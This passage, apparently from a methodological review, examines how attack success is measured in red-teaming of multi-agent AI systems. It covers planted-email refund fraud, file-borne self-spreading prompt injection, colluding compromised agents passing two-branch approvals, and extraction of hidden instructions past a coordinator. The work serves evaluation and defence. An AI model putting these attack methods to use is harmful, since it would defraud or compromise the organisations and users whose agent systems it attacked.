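The last rate in the table leaves out the refund in run 9, which the system would have paid without any attack. Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *SIRAJ*, report their results both with and without such cases. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to rewrite risky test cases until an agent with tools did something unsafe. The attacker had up to three tries at each of 384 cases. All the targets were single agents, but the effect of the denominator is the same for a multi-agent system. With GPT-5-mini as the target, the results were:

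| Denominator | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that the agent refused at first | 25.9% | 49.7% |
| All cases | 62.9% | 74.7% |

Training nearly doubled the attacker's success rate on one measure and raised it by about a fifth on the other. Zhou and colleagues' headline claim of a 100% improvement is based on the cases that were initially refused.

If the agent fails a share *b* of the cases before anyone rewrites them, the two rates are related by

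rate over all cases = *b* + (1 − *b*) × rate over refused cases.

The figures in the table imply that *b* was about 0.5, meaning that GPT-5-mini failed about half of the cases without an attack. The rate over all cases counts that half as successes for both attackers, so the difference between them shrinks from 24 points to 12.

On a single target, the two rates always rank attackers in the same order, because *b* is the same for all of them, but they can rank targets differently. Zhou and colleagues' trained attacker succeeded on 50.5% of initially refused cases against o4-mini with a safety-focused prompt, and on 49.7% against GPT-5-mini without one. Over all cases, its success rate was lower against o4-mini (73.1%) than against GPT-5-mini (74.7%). These differences are small. The order can change because each target refuses a different set of cases, and some targets refuse more of the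 easy ones, so the rate on initially refused cases is measured on different cases for each target.

The rate over refused cases better measures what an attacker adds, while the rate over all cases better measures how often the system fails. Neither rate removes the effect of repetition, because the attacker gets three tries after a single refusal. A fairer test would give the plain request as many tries as the attack before counting a case as "initially refused". In a multi-agent system, the definition must also specify which agent's refusal counts. The policy checker may object to a refund that the orchestrator then approves, and a researcher who looked only for an objection would record a refusal even though the refund was paid.

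### What 44 evaluations counted

Yang and colleagues audited 44 works whose main contribution is to evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. Attack success rate was the most common security measure, but only 13 of the works computed one in their own tests, and one more collected rates that other authors had reported. The 13 used different units and success conditions because they studied different attacks, so readers can't compare, rank or average their rates unless the definitions match.

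Yang and colleagues propose putting the unit in the name, as in "per-message ASR", "per-run ASR" or "per-principal ASR" (a principal is their term for a participating agent), and defining the event that counts as success. For the ten runs above, a researcher could report "per-run ASR for unauthorised payment: 20%". They also want each result to come with the procedure for running the test and the method for verifying success. With these names, readers could see when two rates measure different things, although the rates would still not be comparable.

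Readers can sometimes convert one rate into another if a paper reports enough detail. To turn a count of affected agents into a rate, they need the total number of agents, which Yang and colleagues found stated exactly in only 18 of the 44 works. Yang and colleagues also recorded how closely each work observed its runs. Twenty works used full traces, 20 used the messages or actions of individual agents, two used the outcome of each episode and two used only the final output. A final output can show that the system leaked a secret in its answer, but not that one agent passed the secret to another that had no right to it.

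For Yang and colleagues, a change in accuracy, agreement or behaviour counts as a security failure only if it violates a property that the system was supposed to protect. If a planted email makes the checkers argue for longer before they refuse a refund, the attack has affected the system, but the retailer may not have lost anything it set out to protect. If the policy promises customers an answer within a minute, the same delay could be a successful attack on availability.

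### Where an attack stops

A single success rate for the whole run treats all failures alike. It gives the same score to an email that nobody opens and to one that fools three agents before the fourth stops it. When a paper claims that an attack spreads, Yang and colleagues recommend measuring each stage on the way to the harm, with stages chosen to suit the attack. For the planted email, three stages would be natural:

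P(payment) = P(reach) × P(accept | reach) × P(pay | accept).

The bar means "given that", so P(accept | reach) is the share of opened emails whose claim the records checker accepts. Suppose the customer sends 1,000 emails. The records checker opens 600 and accepts the claim in 300 of those, and the system pays in 120 of those 300. The overall rate is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12.

Each factor depends on a different part of the system. The probability of reaching the agent depends on routing, on filters for incoming mail and on what the agent chooses to open. Jia and colleagues measured a probability of this kind by counting how often the coordinator picked the intended agent. The probability of acceptance depends on whether the agent treats an unverified claim as fact. The probability of payment depends on the policy checker and on the limits of the payment agent's authority.

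A second attack might have the same overall rate for quite different reasons.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the records checker | 60% | 15% |
| Accepted once it has reached the checker | 50% | 80% |
| Leads to payment once accepted | 40% | 100% |
| Overall | 12% | 12% |
| Overall if it always reached the checker | 20% | 80% |

The retailer's only real protection against attack B is that the records checker rarely opens the email. A better subject line could make attack B several times more successful, but attack A would still have to get past two working defences.

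The multiplication is valid if every successful attack passes through the stages in order. If a false claim can also enter through the shared case file, the researcher must count that route separately. The factors can also change together. A new filter that removes the clumsiest emails will lower the first factor, but it may raise the second, because the emails that remain are more convincing. To find the effect of a change, the researcher has to make it and run the test again. Similarly, Yang and colleagues point out that traces can show the order of events but not what caused them, and recommend replaying the run with one step removed or altered.

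*SHARE-BORNE AI VIRUS* (2026) shows why it is useful to measure each stage of an attack separately. It simulates groups of people who each have a private AI assistant. The assistants interact only through files that their users share. The attacker plants a goal in one file, along with instructions for passing it on, and the attack spreads if assistants store this material in memory and copy it into new files. When an uninfected assistant read an affected file, it adopted the goal in 69% of cases with GPT-5.6 Luna and 100% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But only 18% to 55% of reads by uninfected assistants, depending on the model, involved an affected file. The spread was limited mainly because infected assistants often left the attacker's material out of the files they wrote, rather than because assistants resisted what they read. Screening files before people share them would therefore address a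 stage that an overall infection rate does not measure separately.

### How far an attack spreads

Some attacks aim to reach as many agents as possible, and researchers have borrowed measures from epidemiology to describe them. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cowpox*, study agents that chat in random pairs and exchange images. The attacker alters one image so that an agent that has it tends to pick it out and pass it on. Their current infection rate is the number of infected agents in a given round divided by the number of all agents. They use a standard model of its course:

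d*r*/d*t* = β*r*(1 − *r*)/2 − γ*r*.

Here *r* is the infected share, β is the probability that an infected agent passes the infection to its partner, and γ is the probability that an infected agent recovers in a round. If β is below 2γ, the infection dies out. If β is above 2γ, *r* settles at 1 − 2γ/β. With β = 0.5 and γ = 0.1, for example, it settles at 60%.

At that level individual agents continue to catch the infection and recover from it, so given enough time every agent will have had it. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (Ma, Yang and Zhang, 2026) therefore also reports a cumulative infection rate, the share of agents infected at least once. The two rates can be far apart. In one test of the Cowpox defence with 128 agents, 9 (7%) were infected in round 24, but 111 (87%) had been infected at some point. The defence looks nearly successful by the current rate but looks like a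 failure by the cumulative rate. If infected agents can pay out refunds, the cumulative rate matters more, because an agent's recovery doesn't bring the money back. The current rate is more relevant to whether the system will return to normal.

In both papers, whether an agent counts as infected depends on its behaviour in a round. An agent that still has the harmful image in its album but doesn't use it in that round isn't counted, so a low current rate doesn't prove that the images are gone. Ma and colleagues print a formula for the current rate that divides by half the number of agents, which would give 200% if every agent were infected. Their results only make sense if they divided by the full number, as Wu and colleagues do.

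An infection rate doesn't measure how an attack spreads from agent to agent. Sharma, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unifying Quantitative Security Benchmarking for Multi Agent Systems*, propose separate terms for the number of agents compromised (the blast radius), the number of steps from the first compromised agent to the furthest one (the chain length) and the average number of new agents that each compromised agent infects (the amplification factor). In a star network, an attack on the orchestrator can have a large blast radius with a chain length of one. The proposal is conceptual, but *SHARE-BORNE AI VIRUS* contains measurements of this kind. In its largest simulations, with 30 assistants each, those infected early went on to infect between 1.3 and 2.1 others on average. Transmission was very uneven, since 53% of infected assistants infected nobody and the most prolific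 20% caused 69% of transmissions.

*SHARE-BORNE AI VIRUS* measures the length of the infection chain in hops. An assistant infected by the attacker's original file is at hop 1, an assistant infected by a file the first one wrote is at hop 2, and so on. The hop-survival probability S(*h*) is the share of runs in which the infection reaches at least hop *h*. With GPT-5.6 Luna, it was 80% at hop 1 and 24% at hop 4. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it was 100% and 76%.

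These figures underestimate the attack, because a simulation lasts only 10 to 20 time steps and may end while the infection is still spreading. Such a run is called censored, because it shows only the minimum number of hops the infection would have made. The study treats a run as censored if every assistant is infected at the end, or if the run ends within three steps of the last new hop. This applied to 65 of the 69 DeepSeek runs. Counting them as chains that had died out would mistake the simulation's time limit for resistance in the model.

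The study corrects for this with the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard tool of survival analysis:

Ŝ(*h*) = Ŝ(1) × (1 − *d*₁/*n*₁) × (1 − *d*₂/*n*₂) × … × (1 − *d*ₕ₋₁/*n*ₕ₋₁).

Here *n*ⱼ is the number of runs that reached hop *j*, and *d*ⱼ is the number that stopped there without being cut off by the simulation. Suppose ten runs all reach hop 1. Two stop there, the simulation cuts off two more, and six go on to hop 2. Of those six, one stops, two are cut off and three reach hop 3. The uncorrected figure for hop 3 is 3 out of 10, or 30%. The corrected one is (1 − 2/10) × (1 − 1/6), or 67%.

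This correction favours the attack, because a run that the simulation cut off at hop 1 stays in *n*₁ but never enters *d*₁, so it counts as having got past that hop. Excluding such runs at the hop where they were cut off would give (1 − 2/8) × (1 − 1/4), or 56%. The choice matters because so many runs were censored. The corrected estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that 85% of chains were still alive at hop 7, is based on very few observed endings. The larger simulations give it some support, because they ran for up to 60 time steps and chains reached hop 8.

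An and colleagues measure spread without following the infection from agent to agent. They make one agent malicious at a time, record how often the attack determines the system's final response, and give more weight to agents that are further from that response. The result is their Propagation Vulnerability Index:

PVI = Σᵢ (*L*ᵢ / Σⱼ *L*ⱼ) × ASRᵢ,

where *L*ᵢ is the smallest number of steps from agent *i* to the final response, and ASRᵢ is the success rate when agent *i* is malicious. Take a chain of three agents at distances of 3, 2 and 1. In one system the attack succeeds 0%, 30% and 90% of the time from these positions, and in another 90%, 30% and 0%. The average is 40% in both. The PVI is (3 × 0 + 2 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.9)/6 = 25% for the first and (3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.3 + 1 × 0)/6 = 55% for the second, where attacks from the far end get through.

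The PVI is a weighted average, so it isn't the probability of any event. If the attack succeeds equally often from every position, the PVI equals that success rate regardless of the chain's length. It adds little in a star network, where most agents are at the same distance from the final response. Because it is calculated only from that response, it can't be used to identify which agent stopped a failed attack.

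These measures of spread do not measure harm. In run 7 of the refund example, half of the agents repeated the false claim, but the retailer lost nothing. An attacker who controlled only the payment agent would have infected just a quarter of the system, but could take whatever that agent can pay out. "Infected" also needs a definition. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 98% of the assistants in *SHARE-BORNE AI VIRUS* stored the attacker's goal, but only 71% also kept enough of the instructions to pass it on.

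### Safe, or merely incapable

A refund system that never pays anyone has an attack success rate of 0%. Researchers therefore need to report benign task success as well, the share of legitimate tasks that the system completes when nobody attacks it. An and colleagues' tests of defences illustrate the risk of leaving it out. These are their results for hijacking attacks on MetaGPT, a multi-agent design for writing software:

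| Defence | Attack success | Benign task success | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 57.8% | 30.6% |
| AGrail | 11.7% | 6.7% | 0.3% |
| Sandwich | 10.0% | 51.1% | 51.9% |
| ACI-Sentinel | 0.0% | 44.4% | 42.5% |

AGrail, which uses an agent to run safety checks, and Sandwich, which repeats the original task to the model, look equally good in the first column. But with AGrail the system could hardly write software any more. ACI-Sentinel, An and colleagues' own defence, removes everything the task doesn't need from an agent's working state. It stopped all of these attacks but moderately reduced benign success. The last column is a further check, because a system can resist the attacker's instructions and still fail to finish the user's task.

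The same problem affects comparisons between systems that have no added defence. On medical questions with GPT-4o-mini, CAMEL had a hijacking rate of 0%, compared with 47% for AutoGen, another multi-agent design. But without an attack, CAMEL answered only 7% of the questions correctly, while AutoGen answered 67%. An and colleagues attribute CAMEL's apparent robustness to this weakness, because it may have been unable to carry out the injected instructions.

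MABench, the benchmark that Xu and colleagues built for their attack, has the same difficulty in its simulated customer-relations system. On three of the four kinds of engineering task, including code changes, all three models they tested completed every legitimate request. On the fourth, project management, they completed between 63% and 90%. On customer relations the results were much more uneven:

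| Legitimate task | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing sales leads | 55.0% | 90.0% | 100.0% |
| Contacts and accounts | 45.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Deals and opportunities | 0.0% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Communication | 0.0% | 75.0% | 50.0% |
| Payments | 17.5% | 45.0% | 5.0% |

The average over all of MABench's domains is between 65% and 72% for each model, even though the system almost never handles a legitimate deal correctly. When an attack fails to get an unauthorised deal approved, the agents may have recognised the fraud or lost track of the task, as they usually do.

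Attack success can exceed benign success. Xu and colleagues' own attack got unauthorised deals approved in 15% to 25% of cases, depending on the model. A legitimate task counts as a success only if the agents complete the instruction correctly and call all the required tools, whereas an attack needs only the one forbidden action. The compromised agents may also supply information that the system would otherwise have failed to find.

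A better comparison would pair each forbidden action with a permitted version. If the forbidden action is a $5,000 refund with forged approvals, the researcher would also test a request for the same sum with genuine approvals. If the system pays the genuine request and refuses the forged one, it has told them apart. If it pays neither, the failed attack isn't evidence that the system is safe. Researchers should report these outcomes separately and not divide the attack rate by the benign rate, which is zero for deals under GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

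## Which baselines make a fair comparison

Even when researchers match budgets and agree on what counts as success, they still have to choose a baseline, the simpler or older attack they compare the new one with. A success rate of 65% means little if the refund system pays 60% of forbidden refunds when simply asked. Beating each kind of baseline rules out a different explanation for the new attack's success, so a lead of 50 percentage points over one baseline can be weaker evidence than a lead of 5 points over another.

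### What beating each baseline shows

| Baseline | In the refund system | What a method shows by beating it |
|---|---|---|
| The plain harmful request | A clerk simply asks for the forbidden refund | The attack achieves more than asking does |
| The plain request, repeated up to the same budget | The clerk asks 50 times | The attack achieves more than persistence does |
| A single-agent attack, adapted to the system | A known jailbreak, plus an instruction to pass it on to the payment agent | The method copes with several agents better than an older attack with some help |
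| An earlier multi-agent attack | Another published method with the same threat model | The method improves on the best that existed |
| The new method with one part removed or randomised | The same attack on two agents picked at random | That part contributes to the success rate |
| Human red-teamers | Skilled testers with the same access and a fixed number of hours | Automation finds more than people do, or finds it more cheaply |

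The plain request takes little effort to test and can succeed more often than published jailbreaks. *RedCodeAgent* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on agents that write and run code. On 810 risky tasks, such as deleting a protected file, the plain request succeeded 55.5% of the time against an agent called OpenCodeInterpreter, while five published jailbreaks scored between 29.3% and 54.7%. Unlike a chat model, a code agent has to produce working code that does the damage as well as comply, and the jailbreaks didn't help with that. They did help where refusal was the main obstacle. The same agent refused 90% of 160 plain requests for malware, and the GCG jailbreak raised the success rate on those requests from 9.4% to 35.6%.

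RedCodeAgent chooses among several jailbreaks and rewrites the request after each failure. It succeeded on 45.6% of tasks against the multi-agent system MetaGPT, compared with 25.0% for the plain request. MetaGPT refused only 2.5% of the plain requests, so in most of the failures it attempted the task but didn't produce the harmful effect. Overcoming refusals can therefore explain very little of the 21-point lead, which must come mainly from getting MetaGPT to carry out the task properly. Without the plain request as a baseline, a reader would probably have attributed most of RedCodeAgent's success to overcoming refusals.

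Repeating the plain request tests whether a method works better than simply retrying. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend this comparison for every new jailbreak that reports a top-1-of-*K* rate, and they suggest the random rewordings of Best-of-N as a harder test. Guo and colleagues gave four of the jailbreaks up to three rounds each, while RedCodeAgent could take up to 35 actions per task. The extra rounds raised the best jailbreak to 59.1%, compared with RedCodeAgent's 72.5%. But they did not test the plain request with retries, although it had beaten all four jailbreaks when each had a single attempt.

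Zhou and colleagues used two controls that help separate the effect of repeated tries from learning. Each control had three tries, as did the attacker under test. One wrote three attacks independently. The other saw its earlier attacks and was told they had failed, but didn't see what the agent had done in response. An attacker that beats both must be benefiting from something other than repetition, such as training or seeing the agent's behaviour.

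An older attack designed for one agent usually has to be adapted before it can work against several. *IP Leakage Attacks Targeting LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents MASLEAK, which tries to copy a company's multi-agent system by extracting every agent's instructions and tools through the public interface. The older extraction attacks cannot carry the stolen text from agent to agent until it appears in the final answer, so Wang and colleagues added simple parts to their baselines to do this. Averaged over seven measures of how much they recovered, three older attacks still scored only 7% to 9%, while MASLEAK scored 74%. The adaptation makes this result more informative, because it was already known that an unmodified attack would fail to pass the text along.

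The added parts were generic, however, whereas MASLEAK ties its text to the target system's subject area. When Wang and colleagues removed that connection, every measure fell below 35%. Much of MASLEAK's lead seems to depend on this connection, and the older attacks might also have done better with it. Testing a method with a part removed can therefore explain why it outperforms others, which a comparison of whole methods does not.

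Removal tests matter most when a new method contains its own baselines. RedCodeAgent's toolbox includes four of the jailbreaks that Guo and colleagues compare it with, so it should do at least as well as any one of them. A better comparison is with all the baselines tried one after another. Guo and colleagues also ran this comparison, and report that RedCodeAgent had a higher success rate and took less time.

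Comparisons with human red-teamers are rarer, and the result depends heavily on who the people are. A study should report how many took part, how experienced they were, how long they had and which tools they could use. (The section on evolving attackers describes such a comparison for a system called GPT-Red.) People can also replace one part of an automated attack. Wang and colleagues compared versions of MASLEAK in which either people or a language model wrote the instruction that triggers the leak. The average scores were almost the same, at 77.1% and 76.7%.

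### Conditions to match

A good baseline can still lose unfairly if the researchers test it under worse conditions.

| Condition | What both attacks should have |
|---|---|
| Access | The same ways into the system and the same feedback, in development and in testing |
| Knowledge | The same information about the agents' roles, the topology and the underlying models |
| Compromise budget | The same number of agents, with the same freedom to choose them |
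| Attack budget | The same number of runs, including runs made in preparation |
| Tuning effort | The same opportunity to adjust the attack to this particular system |
| Attacker model | The same language model writing the attacks |

An attack and its baselines need the same access to the target during development as well as testing, because many methods have more access during training. The attacker in *Agent Against Agent*, for example, sees the target's output at every step during training but cannot see inside the target during testing. A baseline developed without that access would be at a disadvantage even if both attacks were tested under identical conditions.

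The compromise budget includes which agents the attacker can target, as well as how many. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents AiTM ("Agent-in-the-Middle"), an attack that intercepts the messages sent to one agent and uses them to write instructions that steer that agent. In a system of three agents that debate a question in a fixed order, AiTM changed the answer as intended 43.9% of the time when it intercepted the second agent's messages and 95.3% when it intercepted the third's. An attacker who can choose the agent is therefore much stronger than one who must target the agent the researcher assigns.

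Tuning effort is the hardest condition to match. He, Lin and colleagues wrote the instructions for their attack, AiTM, at three levels of persuasiveness. In the same three-agent system, the success rate rose from 13.6% at the lowest level to 30.3% at the middle and 43.9% at the highest. Someone who adapted AiTM to a new system using the least persuasive wording might therefore measure only about a third of the success rate it can reach. Researchers naturally spend months improving their own attack and perhaps a few days on each rival. They could reduce this bias by giving every method the same number of trial runs on a separate set of goals, and by publishing the adapted versions so that the methods' inventors can object.

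The choice of attacker model also affects the comparison. In one test, a stronger attacker model raised AiTM's success rate by 14 points. If a new method uses a newer attacker model than its baseline does, the results partly reflect the difference between the models.

### MAStrike with two compromised agents

Xu and colleagues published MAStrike, a method for choosing which agents to take over and what they should report, in June 2026. To choose the agents, they first replace the outputs of various groups of agents with adversarial ones and record how often the forbidden action occurs. From these trials they estimate each agent's importance and the extra effect of each pair, using Shapley values, a way of dividing credit that the next section explains. For a new goal, MAStrike picks the pair with the highest combined score on the most similar earlier tasks. A red-teaming agent running on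 Gemini 3.1 Pro then writes mutually supporting false reports for the two agents. If the attack fails, the red-teaming agent works out which check blocked it and tries again, up to three times in all.

In one case, the system refunded $192,000 to a customer who had paid $153,600. The attacker controlled two agents. The one that reads payment histories reported that the full $192,000 was eligible for a refund, and the one that checks financial policy reported that nobody else needed to approve it. The other agents behaved normally and sent the money.

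These are the average success rates with two compromised agents:

| Attack | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMAS | 0.0% | 2.3% | 15.3% |
| GCA | 0.0% | 2.8% | 14.0% |
| AutoTransform | 1.0% | 1.0% | 19.4% |
| AiTM | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MAStrike | 61.8% | 55.6% | 51.0% |

The lead is too large to be due to chance, but the baselines leave several possible causes open.

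Three of the four baselines are fixed attacks. TAMAS is hand-written text from a benchmark by Kavathekar and colleagues, who wanted to measure the weaknesses of many systems rather than build the strongest possible attack. GCA uses templates for colluding agents, and AutoTransform has a language model rewrite an agent's profile. Xu and colleagues adapted the prompts of all three to their own systems and ran each attack once per case, with no correction after a failure, while MAStrike had up to three attempts.

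The extra attempts matter very little, at least in the finance system. On Opus 4.7, MAStrike succeeded there in 152 of 200 cases. If each of the 48 failures took the full three runs and every success took only one, the total would be 296 runs, or 1.48 per case. Xu and colleagues' cost table lists exactly 1.48. Assuming both figures describe the same runs, virtually every success came on the first attempt. MAStrike would then have beaten the fixed attacks by about the same margin with a single attempt, and its procedure for diagnosing failures and trying again, which Xu and colleagues present as a central part of the method, would have added almost nothing.

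The figure of 1.48 is too small to include the runs that MAStrike needs to estimate which agents matter. For this estimate, Xu and colleagues sampled 64 groups of agents per domain and built 80 tasks. If they ran every group on every task, that makes 5,120 runs per domain, or about 26 more for each of the 200 finance cases. These runs are needed only once, and later attacks can reuse the results, but the baselines had one run per case. A simple attack that works in 2% of runs on every case would succeed at least once on about 42% of cases if it had 27 runs at each. Extra runs might still have achieved very little on Opus 4.7, where the fixed attacks almost never worked, but they could have narrowed the gap considerably on Gemini.

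Gemini's average also combines very different results for different kinds of attack. Among attacks that bypass production safety checks, TAMAS and GCA each succeeded 60% of the time, AutoTransform 73% and MAStrike 100%. In attacks on governance procedures, AutoTransform reached 60.0% and MAStrike 66.7%. AutoTransform was slightly ahead on violations of privacy and consent, with 12.5% to MAStrike's 10.0%. When three quite different attacks all do so well in one category, the system may perform those actions with little or no adversarial pressure. The obvious check would be to submit the malicious request on its own, with no agent compromised, but the comparison doesn't include this. Xu and colleagues may already have some of the data, because the groups they sampled for the importance estimates include the empty one.

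Xu and colleagues also designed the benchmark so that an attack needs collusion to succeed. Two separate branches of agents have to approve each sensitive action, so one compromised agent should not be enough. They had good reason to do this, since banks and software companies separate duties in the same way, and a benchmark that any single compromised agent could defeat would be a poor test of such systems. But the design also favours a method that coordinates two agents' reports over methods that don't. When Xu and colleagues gave the baselines more agents to control, the success rates sometimes fell because the compromised agents contradicted each other.

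### How AiTM went from 99% to zero

AiTM had looked like a strong attack in tests by its inventors, He, Lin and colleagues. They tried it on two frameworks for building multi-agent systems, with four topologies, four sets of tasks and two goals, and intercepted the messages to one agent each time. All the agents ran on GPT-4o. Success rates ranged from 40.7% to 99.3% across the 64 combinations. They had no baseline, because they found no existing benchmark for attacks on communication between agents.

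AiTM scored zero in all 30 combinations of model and risk category that Xu and colleagues tested. This may be partly because they used newer models instead of GPT-4o, but their tests also differed from the earlier ones in many other ways.

| | AiTM's original tests | Xu and colleagues' tests |
|---|---|---|
| Target models | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Agents under attack | One | Up to two |
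| Successful outcome | The system refuses to help, changes an answer or adds an unwanted function to a program | The system uses a forbidden tool |
| Checks to overcome | Few or none designed for security | Two branches that must both approve |

Getting a system to refuse a request is much easier than getting it to move money past two sets of checks. An attack can also score zero because it started from the wrong place. He, Lin and colleagues tested AiTM on ChatDev, a multi-agent system that imitates a software company. The attack scored 0% when it intercepted messages to the chief executive or the chief product officer, and between 45% and 69% with the chief technology officer or the programmer. The first two agents take no part in the coding phase, and ChatDev fixes the goal and output of each phase in advance.

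The procedure for transferring attacks may have put AiTM at a further disadvantage. Xu and colleagues developed both AiTM's and MAStrike's attacks against Opus 4.7 and reused the resulting text on GPT-5.5 and Gemini, so that the comparison would be fair and neither method would have direct access to those two models. The original AiTM, however, writes a new instruction each time it intercepts a message, and text prepared in advance can't respond to those messages. AiTM also had no recorded success on Opus 4.7, so the reused text had already failed on the model it was developed against. This would help to explain why AiTM scored zero on Gemini, where unoptimised attacks scored between 14% and 19%.

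There is also a small discrepancy in the number of runs. AiTM stops early only if it succeeds, so an attack that always failed would have used exactly 3.00 runs per finance case. The reported average is 2.94, so at least six of the 200 cases ended early. Perhaps a few attacks worked during development and failed when Xu and colleagues repeated them. Counting those attacks could add only a few points to AiTM's score, but the discrepancy is a reason to look at the individual runs.

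Running the adapted version of AiTM on one of its original GPT-4o systems would serve as a positive control, a test that ought to succeed if the adaptation works. If the attack still succeeded most of the time, the zeros would be good evidence that AiTM cannot defeat checks like those in MABench. Failure on the original system would mean that the adaptation was at fault. Until someone runs this control, the gap shows only that one implementation of AiTM failed against these systems, not that intercepting messages is a worse idea than MAStrike's.

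### The missing test with randomly chosen agents

MAStrike combines a way of choosing agents with a way of writing their false reports. Xu and colleagues conclude from the main comparison that modelling the agents' importance and interactions is critical. But the baselines lack both MAStrike's choice of agents and its coordinated writing, so either could explain its lead. The natural control would keep the red-teaming agent and give it two randomly chosen agents. Neither the paper nor its appendix reports this test.

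The closest evidence is a chart of success rates for different pairs of agents in the engineering system. The rates vary greatly by pair and by task, so the choice of pair matters. But the chart comes from the trials in which Xu and colleagues replaced the agents' outputs, not from attacks by the red-teaming agent. It also can't show that MAStrike chooses pairs better than a simple rule would.

A simple rule for choosing which pair of agents to control could do quite well. The finance system has six agents that the attacker may control, three in each of the two branches that must approve an action. Of the 15 possible pairs, nine have one agent in each branch. An attacker who knew only the organisation chart could pick one of these nine at random. An attacker who had also read the role descriptions could probably guess that a dishonest refund requires the agents for payment history and financial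 policy, which is the pair MAStrike used for the $192,000 refund. Three controls would be useful: a random pair, a random pair with one agent from each branch, and a pair that a person or a language model picks from the role descriptions. The same red-teaming agent should write the attacks for all of them.

MAStrike's success rate in finance on Opus 4.7 was 76%. If random pairs from opposite branches reached 70%, the coordinated writing would account for nearly all of MAStrike's lead, and the thousands of preparatory runs would hardly be worth doing. A rate of 20% would instead strongly support Xu and colleagues' claim about choosing agents.

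### ReMAS and three attacks designed for single models

In an October 2026 paper, Jia and colleagues describe a method called ReMAS. To extract an agent's hidden instructions, a query must get the coordinator (their word for the orchestrator) to select that agent, still work after any rewriting on the way, and then get the agent to output the instructions.

ReMAS divides this work between two copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Jia and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning. One copy rewrites an existing extraction prompt to make it stronger, and its reward depends on how closely the agent's response matches the true hidden instructions. The other copy writes a template to go around the rewritten prompt. Its reward depends on how closely the text the coordinator forwards matches that prompt, and is zero if the coordinator chooses the wrong agent. At test time, ReMAS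 sends only one query per case.

The baselines are PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds up a library of attack strategies that have worked before. Jia and colleagues tested all four attacks on seven types of agent, with 100 cases for each type. In every case the coordinator had three agents to choose from. Averaged over the seven types, the results were:

| Attack | Reached the intended agent | Extracted its instructions | Extracted, among queries that reached the agent |
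|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 24% | 6% | 26% |
| TAP | 20% | 4% | 21% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 62% | 21% | 34% |
| ReMAS | 99% | 81% | 81% |

The last column is the second figure divided by the first, since an attack can't extract an agent's instructions without reaching that agent.

A coordinator that chose among the three agents at random would pick the right one 33% of the time. PAIR and TAP did worse than that, so they evidently failed to direct their queries to the intended agent. Jia and colleagues attribute the two attacks' low success rates to a failure to extract instructions even from the agents they reached. That failure looks milder in the last column, where PAIR succeeded with about a quarter of the queries that arrived and AutoDAN-Turbo with about a third. AutoDAN-Turbo's advantage over PAIR came mostly from getting more queries to the intended agent.

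### How much of the gap is routing

ReMAS's lead over AutoDAN-Turbo is 59 points. It is tempting to ask how many of those points come from better routing and how many from better extraction. The success rate is the product of the two:

P(success) = P(reach) × P(extract | reach).

Multiplying the routing rate by the extraction rate gives a success rate of 0.624 × 0.339 = 0.211 for AutoDAN-Turbo and 0.991 × 0.813 = 0.806 for ReMAS. If AutoDAN-Turbo had ReMAS's routing rate but kept its own extraction rate, its success rate would rise to 0.991 × 0.339 = 0.336, a gain of 12 points, and better extraction would add the other 47. If it matched ReMAS's extraction rate first, its success rate would rise to 0.624 × 0.813 = 0.507, a gain of 30 points, and better routing would add the other 30.

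| What improves first | Points from routing | Points from extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | 12 | 47 |
| Extraction | 30 | 30 |

Routing therefore accounts for either a fifth or half of the gap, and both answers are valid. Delivering more queries to the right agent helps more when each delivered query is more likely to succeed, so about 17 of the 59 points appear only when both routing and extraction improve. The order of substitution determines which factor gets credit for those points. Averaging over the two orders gives 21 points to routing and 38 to extraction, but this split is only a convention for dividing the shared points.

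The calculation probably gives the extraction prompt too much credit. The coordinator can rewrite a query and remove the harmful part before sending it to the right agent. That counts as successful routing followed by failed extraction, although the attack failed because the harmful part was never delivered. Jia and colleagues trained their template to prevent this. In their tests on three systems without a coordinator, where ReMAS used only its rewritten prompts, its average lead over AutoDAN-Turbo was between 7 and 20 points. This also suggests that much of the 59-point gap depends on getting past the coordinator.

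### What ReMAS could see in training

Jia and colleagues gave all the attacks the same attacker model, target models and starting collection of extraction prompts, along with the name or function of the intended agent. AutoDAN-Turbo built its strategy library on the training data, while PAIR and TAP ran directly on the test cases.

Jia and colleagues also used internal signals to train ReMAS. They calculated the rewards using the coordinator's choice of agent and the exact text it forwarded. The reward for the rewritten prompts also required the training agents' true hidden instructions. The list of information available to the baselines contains only the extraction prompts and the agents' names or functions. If AutoDAN-Turbo received only final answers in training, it had no direct way to distinguish whether an attack failed because the coordinator chose another agent, the coordinator rewrote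 the query, or the agent refused.

Jia and colleagues point out that these signals served only to make training more efficient and that ReMAS had no access to them at test time. Access during training is a realistic assumption, since an attacker can build a private imitation of the target system and observe its internals. But the same attacker could also give those signals to AutoDAN-Turbo. The amount of training differed too. With 150 steps, 120 prompts per step and six outputs per prompt, each of ReMAS's two models would have produced about 108,000 outputs in training. A comparison that counts only the budget used at test time therefore favours ReMAS.

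### A crossed test

ReMAS's two parts are separable, so a researcher could combine each of them with parts of other attacks. The test would cross several extraction prompts with the presence or absence of ReMAS's template:

| Extraction prompt | Without the template | With the template |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, unchanged | Unknown | Unknown |
| AutoDAN-Turbo's prompt | 21% | 34%, if the template improves only routing |
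| ReMAS's rewritten prompt | 51%, if the coordinator routes it as well as AutoDAN-Turbo's | 81% |

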